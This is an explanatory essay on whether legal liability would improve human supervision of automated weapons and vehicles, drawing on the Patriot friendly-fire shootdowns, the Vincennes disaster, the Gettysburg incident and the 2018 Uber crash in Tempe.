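At the experts' March 2026 session, the number of states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted 66 parties to the CCW among these supporters. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, which completed their three-year task.

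The treaty's Review Conference was then to decide what to do next. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* lists the meeting for 16–20 November 2026 in Geneva. Any new treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and most of those states would also have to change their own criminal or military law before a court could punish an inattentive operator.

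## What have accidents and their aftermath shown about blame?

In the *Vincennes* disaster of 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, crews shot down the wrong aircraft with automated weapons. Military investigators mostly blamed equipment, training and the pressure of combat, and the armed forces punished almost nobody. These accidents show what each crew could have checked, which limits how much any law could have helped. They can't show how the same crews would have acted under a stricter law.

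### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery detected a British Tornado descending towards an air base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

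The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. Four things might have revealed the mistake:

- An encrypted IFF reply. The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen didn't know about.
- An unencrypted IFF reply. All coalition aircraft used this system, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment.
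- A wider picture of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
- Time. The Tornado's flight path was about to change, and the system would then probably have reclassified it.

The crew could only make a radio call or wait. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. A crew that thinks a missile is a minute away will fear it much more than a possible trial months later.

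The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including rules of engagement that gave friendly aircraft too little protection, computer criteria that were too broad for the missiles Iraq had, and crew training that neglected false alarms. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the crew and that the military did not charge or discipline anyone.

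The crew already had the authority to hold fire, so clearer liability could only have changed how they used it. Under a negligence rule, they could have argued that they followed their Army training. Under strict liability, they might have waited, but other crews would also have waited when facing real missiles.

### Ten seconds or a minute

According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Cummings cites a 2003 report by the Army's air and missile defence command for the figure of ten seconds, and applies that figure to both Patriot shootdowns.

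The two figures, ten seconds and one minute, probably measure different things. Cummings describes the time operators had to veto a solution the computer had already reached, whereas the inquiry's figure covers the whole decision about the Tornado. In a student presentation at MIT, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli (2004) allows an officer 10 to 60 seconds to verify a target, so the two figures may be the ends of the usual range. These are inferences, since none of the sources explains the difference.

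For the Tornado, the inquiry's estimate that the crew had a minute to act is more reliable than the ten-second figure, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The longer time slightly strengthens the case for liability. A crew worried about being held liable might have radioed the neighbouring battery within a minute, but ten seconds would have been too short to call anyone. It is unknown whether that battery could have identified the Tornado.

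### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot, later led the Army's research on keeping Patriot operators vigilant.

On 2 April 2003, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

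The official summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) differs in some details. Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Each site's report made the other two more confident. If the same interference misled both batteries, their agreement did not confirm that the missile was real. A conscientious operator who called the other battery to check would have been told that it was.

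Neither account gives the time the crews had to decide. Fear of punishment could hardly have corrected the tactical director's mistake, because he was already trying not to fire too soon. He either didn't know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. Liability might have given him a reason to study the system harder beforehand, but the Army decided how much training he got.

He could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board thought he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand, according to Hawley. Hawley considers the board's view hindsight, since the crew probably never knew they were shooting at an F/A-18. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, so commanders may have rejected the board's advice. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

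### A reliable weapon that was often wrong

The Patriot seems very reliable or quite unreliable, depending on whether its errors are compared with the number of times it observed friendly aircraft or the number of targets it fired at. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign, and Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The units wrongly shot down two. But they fired at only nine real ballistic missiles, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

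The second figure matters more to someone who approves engagements. With nine correct recommendations for every two wrong ones, an operator who thinks that engaging a false target is as bad as failing to engage a real one should overrule the system if the evidence is more than about 4.5 times as likely to come from a false target as from a real one. If the weapon were right 98% of the time, the threshold would be 49 times. The crews couldn't have known the ratio before the war, and they had very little evidence of their own to weigh.

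Other people had better warning. Training exercises had repeatedly shown that the encrypted IFF system performed badly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. After reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War, Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about using the Patriot in automatic mode. An Army investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. In the meantime, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which officers' skills in keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles.

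The Patriot also had to be under "positive human control", a requirement Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience it had little effect, because officials considered it met if somebody was sitting at the console. This is one expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests an army can make a person formally responsible for a weapon without changing how that person supervises it.

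### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the climbing Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The crew could still misunderstand the data in several ways.

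The military identification friend or foe (IFF) code that the crew took for the airliner's may have come from another aircraft. An operator had pointed the IFF query at the area around the airport, and its range setting didn't automatically follow the airliner.

*Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (Hew, 2017) describes how the airliner's track number also changed, from 4474 to 4131, after the *Vincennes* and another US ship merged their tracks. The number 4474 then passed to an aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, at least one sailor seems to have typed in that number and read the wrong plane's data.

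Cummings blames the display, which didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors had to work that out during a battle by comparing altitude readings from different times, in their heads or on paper. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), puts more weight on the crew. They say Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, and they present the disaster as a case of bias against automation.

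The official documents don't fully support that account. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft and that its sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14. The altitude data were correct, but there is little evidence that the crew saw the correct figures and disbelieved them. The crew more likely misread the data or looked up the wrong aircraft. The *Vincennes* is therefore a poor example of people overruling a machine that was right (over-rejection), although writers often use it as one.

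The captain had less than five minutes after learning of the possible threat. The false report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. He received one useful warning, when an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

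### A captain who was already responsible

A warship's captain is responsible for everything the ship does, so a law probably couldn't have made that responsibility much clearer, but it could have changed which mistake the captain feared more. In 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the *Stark*, and the Navy had reprimanded its captain for failing to defend it. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they didn't have to wait for an attacker to shoot first and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews.

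Accountability in the Gulf therefore encouraged captains to fire. Nobody can show that the *Stark* influenced this captain's decision, but he had good reason to expect harsh questions if he held back and lost his ship. A penalty for shooting down civilians might have balanced that pressure and led him to take the officer's warning more seriously. It might also have made the captain of a ship that was really under attack hesitate to fire, and some of his crew might have died as a result.

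The investigators considered action against officers as senior as the admiral in charge of the Gulf task force, but decided against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1 Vincennes Officer May Be Disciplined in Disaster*. They recommended only a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defences. The letter was supposed to teach rather than punish and would have stayed out of his personnel file. Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn because the publicity would have turned it into a punishment. They said that the captain had acted reasonably and that Iran was mostly to blame.

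Some naval officers were surprised that nobody faced discipline. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports that the commander of a nearby frigate wrote that the *Vincennes* had behaved aggressively throughout the month he watched it, and that officers had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser". If he was right, the captain's superiors could have acted weeks earlier, with far more time to think than the captain had on the day of the shootdown.

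The Pentagon did plan practical changes. Crowe suggested a display that would show directly whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have given even a frightened crew a better chance of noticing its mistake.

### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and her colleagues offer another explanation for how well crews supervise these weapons. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can do much the same things, including firing without human approval, but the two services chose to use them differently.

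| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Automatic engagement as the default, in 2002 guidance | Preference for human decisions |
| Identifying aircraft | Crews inclined to accept the system's answer | Several qualified sailors involved, even in autonomous mode |
| Training | "Rote drills" and trust in the system | Warnings that IFF equipment may fail |

Hawley also says that the Army concentrated on certifying crews for duty rather than building their skill, and then moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. An operator's fear of punishment has little to do with these problems. If Kahn's team is right, a service could improve supervision by changing its doctrine, training and staffing without changing the law.

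The comparison is only suggestive, however. Kahn and colleagues don't compare how often each service makes mistakes, and ships and Patriot batteries face different threats with different numbers of people. The Navy training manual they use dates from 1991, so it isn't evidence of how the *Vincennes* crew trained three years earlier. Under the manual, sailors should also assume that an aircraft is hostile if time is short and the aircraft gives no correct IFF reply, which is roughly how the Army crew came to shoot down the Tornado.

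Navy crews may also supervise better partly because they feel more responsible. The same manual tells sailors that their duties require "total commitment", which Kahn's team sees as placing the burden of responsibility on them. But the comparison can't separate the effect of feeling responsible from the effects of having more people and better training.

A recent accident also suggests that the Navy has not solved the problem. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) describes how the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US F/A-18s over the Red Sea on 21 December 2024. One missile hit its target as or after the crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The ship's IFF equipment and a data link had been failing for weeks, but sailors assumed that both were working. They also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. After a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," the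 officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire.

The watch crew were "not adequately trained or proficient", according to Task & Purpose. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a senior officer who also blamed sailors for not following procedures and not challenging one another forcefully. Liability could plausibly reduce those two failures, because people can choose to follow a procedure or speak up.

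The Navy removed the captain from his post the next month and hasn't said what else it did. Accounts that aircrew had shared with squadron mates reached social media through a third party. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or being held accountable. Excusing everyone also has a downside, since crews may stop trusting the people who are supposed to protect them.

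### What punishment can deter

Criminologists have studied deterrence mainly in ordinary crime. In a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence does. A new offence with a heavy maximum penalty would therefore do little to deter operators if prosecutors rarely used it. No criminal convictions were reported for any of the four shootdowns described here, and an operator who knew that would probably not expect to be convicted.

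Inadvertent errors are harder still to deter, because the threat of punishment works by influencing a choice. The tactical director forgot what his order would do, and the sailor who typed 4474 thought he was looking up the right aircraft, so neither chose to make a mistake. The psychologist James Reason distinguished errors like these from violations, in which someone knowingly departs from a rule.

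Punishment could still influence choices that make errors more likely, such as looking at a phone, skipping a required check or signing a log without reading the screen. These choices happen much more often than fatal accidents, so a commander who looks for them can find and punish them regularly. By Nagin's reasoning, a small penalty for skipping a check, imposed nearly every time, should deter operators more than a long prison sentence that almost none will face.

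### The safety driver in Arizona

Prosecutors did hold a supervisor liable in one civilian case. In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez had been looking down, and investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her. They thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

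They also criticised Uber, which had cut the number of people in each car from two to one and had done too little about complacency. It recorded its drivers on camera but rarely checked the footage.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

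The Uber crash makes a stronger case for liability than any of the shootdowns, because Vasquez had a clear view of the road and several seconds to brake, and looking away is closer to a choice than misreading an altitude. But drivers who kill someone could already face prosecution, and she looked away anyway. If Uber had regularly reviewed the footage of its drivers, it might have caught them looking away before anyone died.

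It is hard to say whether the prosecution made other safety drivers more careful. Before prosecutors charged Vasquez, Uber had already put a second person back in its cars and begun monitoring drivers in real time, so any improvement could have come from those changes.

### Protecting people who report errors

Punishment may also stop people from reporting mistakes. Fatal engagements are rare, but near misses are more common, and an army can learn from them if crews report them. An operator who almost approved a false target when nobody was watching has little reason to mention it if the report could lead to prosecution.

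Denmark changed its law in 2001 because air traffic controllers risked punishment when they reported their own mistakes. The new law gave them confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported an incident promptly, though not for accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic service, controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the first year under the new law.

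Controllers' performance can't have worsened 60-fold in a year, so most of the increase must reflect a greater willingness to report, and perhaps a broader view of what should be reported. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase. The duty to report is itself a legal responsibility, and it may have worked because people can easily choose to file a report. The counts also don't show whether flying became safer.

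Inquiries also depend on honesty. The British board that investigated the loss of the Tornado said it could not have established as accurately what happened without the US Army's help, which included statements from American personnel. Those personnel might have said much less if they had expected a trial.

More reports don't help if nobody acts on them. Before 2003 the Army already knew about near misses and IFF failures, and Hawley had written his warning, but the Army lacked someone with the authority and the motivation to fix the problems.

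### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

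The Uber case partly fits this description. Vasquez had more control than many operators do, but investigators also found serious failures at the company, and she was the only one convicted. The experiment with pairs of engineering students suggested that people who watch someone use an automated system tend to overrate that person's part in the result, which may make outcomes like hers more likely.

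The military cases fit the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. The Army board's proposed reprimand for the tactical director looks like an example, but Central Command announced no punishment. Investigators completely cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado, and Carlucci withdrew the only letter of censure over the *Vincennes*. Armed forces may be reluctant to blame their own people, especially when a trial would draw attention to senior officers' decisions. The operators in these cases escaped blame, and so did nearly everyone who could have given them better equipment or training.

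Early blame can also rest on wrong facts. Crowe first announced that the Iranian airliner was diving, flying at over 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor. Investigators found that it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. These errors made the crew look better, but errors in another case could just as easily condemn an innocent operator.

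### Punishing only gross neglect, or someone else

Supporters of liability can answer many of these objections by limiting liability to gross neglect. Operators could then report honest mistakes without being punished, but would still face punishment for watching a film on duty or repeatedly faking a required check.

But such a rule would have made little difference to the shootdowns, because none of them appears to have involved gross neglect. The Tornado crew followed their rules, the tactical director misunderstood an order's effect, and the *Vincennes* crew misread information during a battle. Operators may also not know what a court would count as gross neglect, and fear that their actions would qualify could still discourage them from reporting.

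The other reply is to hold commanders and designers liable instead of operators. They chose the Patriot's broad classification criteria, sent a battery to war before its communications equipment arrived, and left a faulty IFF system in service. They had months or years to make these decisions, and in some cases had written warnings, so the threat of a penalty would have had much more time to influence them than an operator with a minute to decide.

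Responsibility at that level is harder to assign, because many people share it. The admiral who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote of the *Gettysburg* that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the carrier group. But he didn't design the IFF equipment, and the captain who lost his post hadn't decided how little his ship would train with the group. A designer who fears a lawsuit may also add warnings and paperwork that protect the company without helping the operator.

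Commanders under pressure can overreact as well. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in April 2003, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another friendly-fire accident much less likely, but Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The restriction effectively took the Patriot out of the war, and the troops it protected were lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles.
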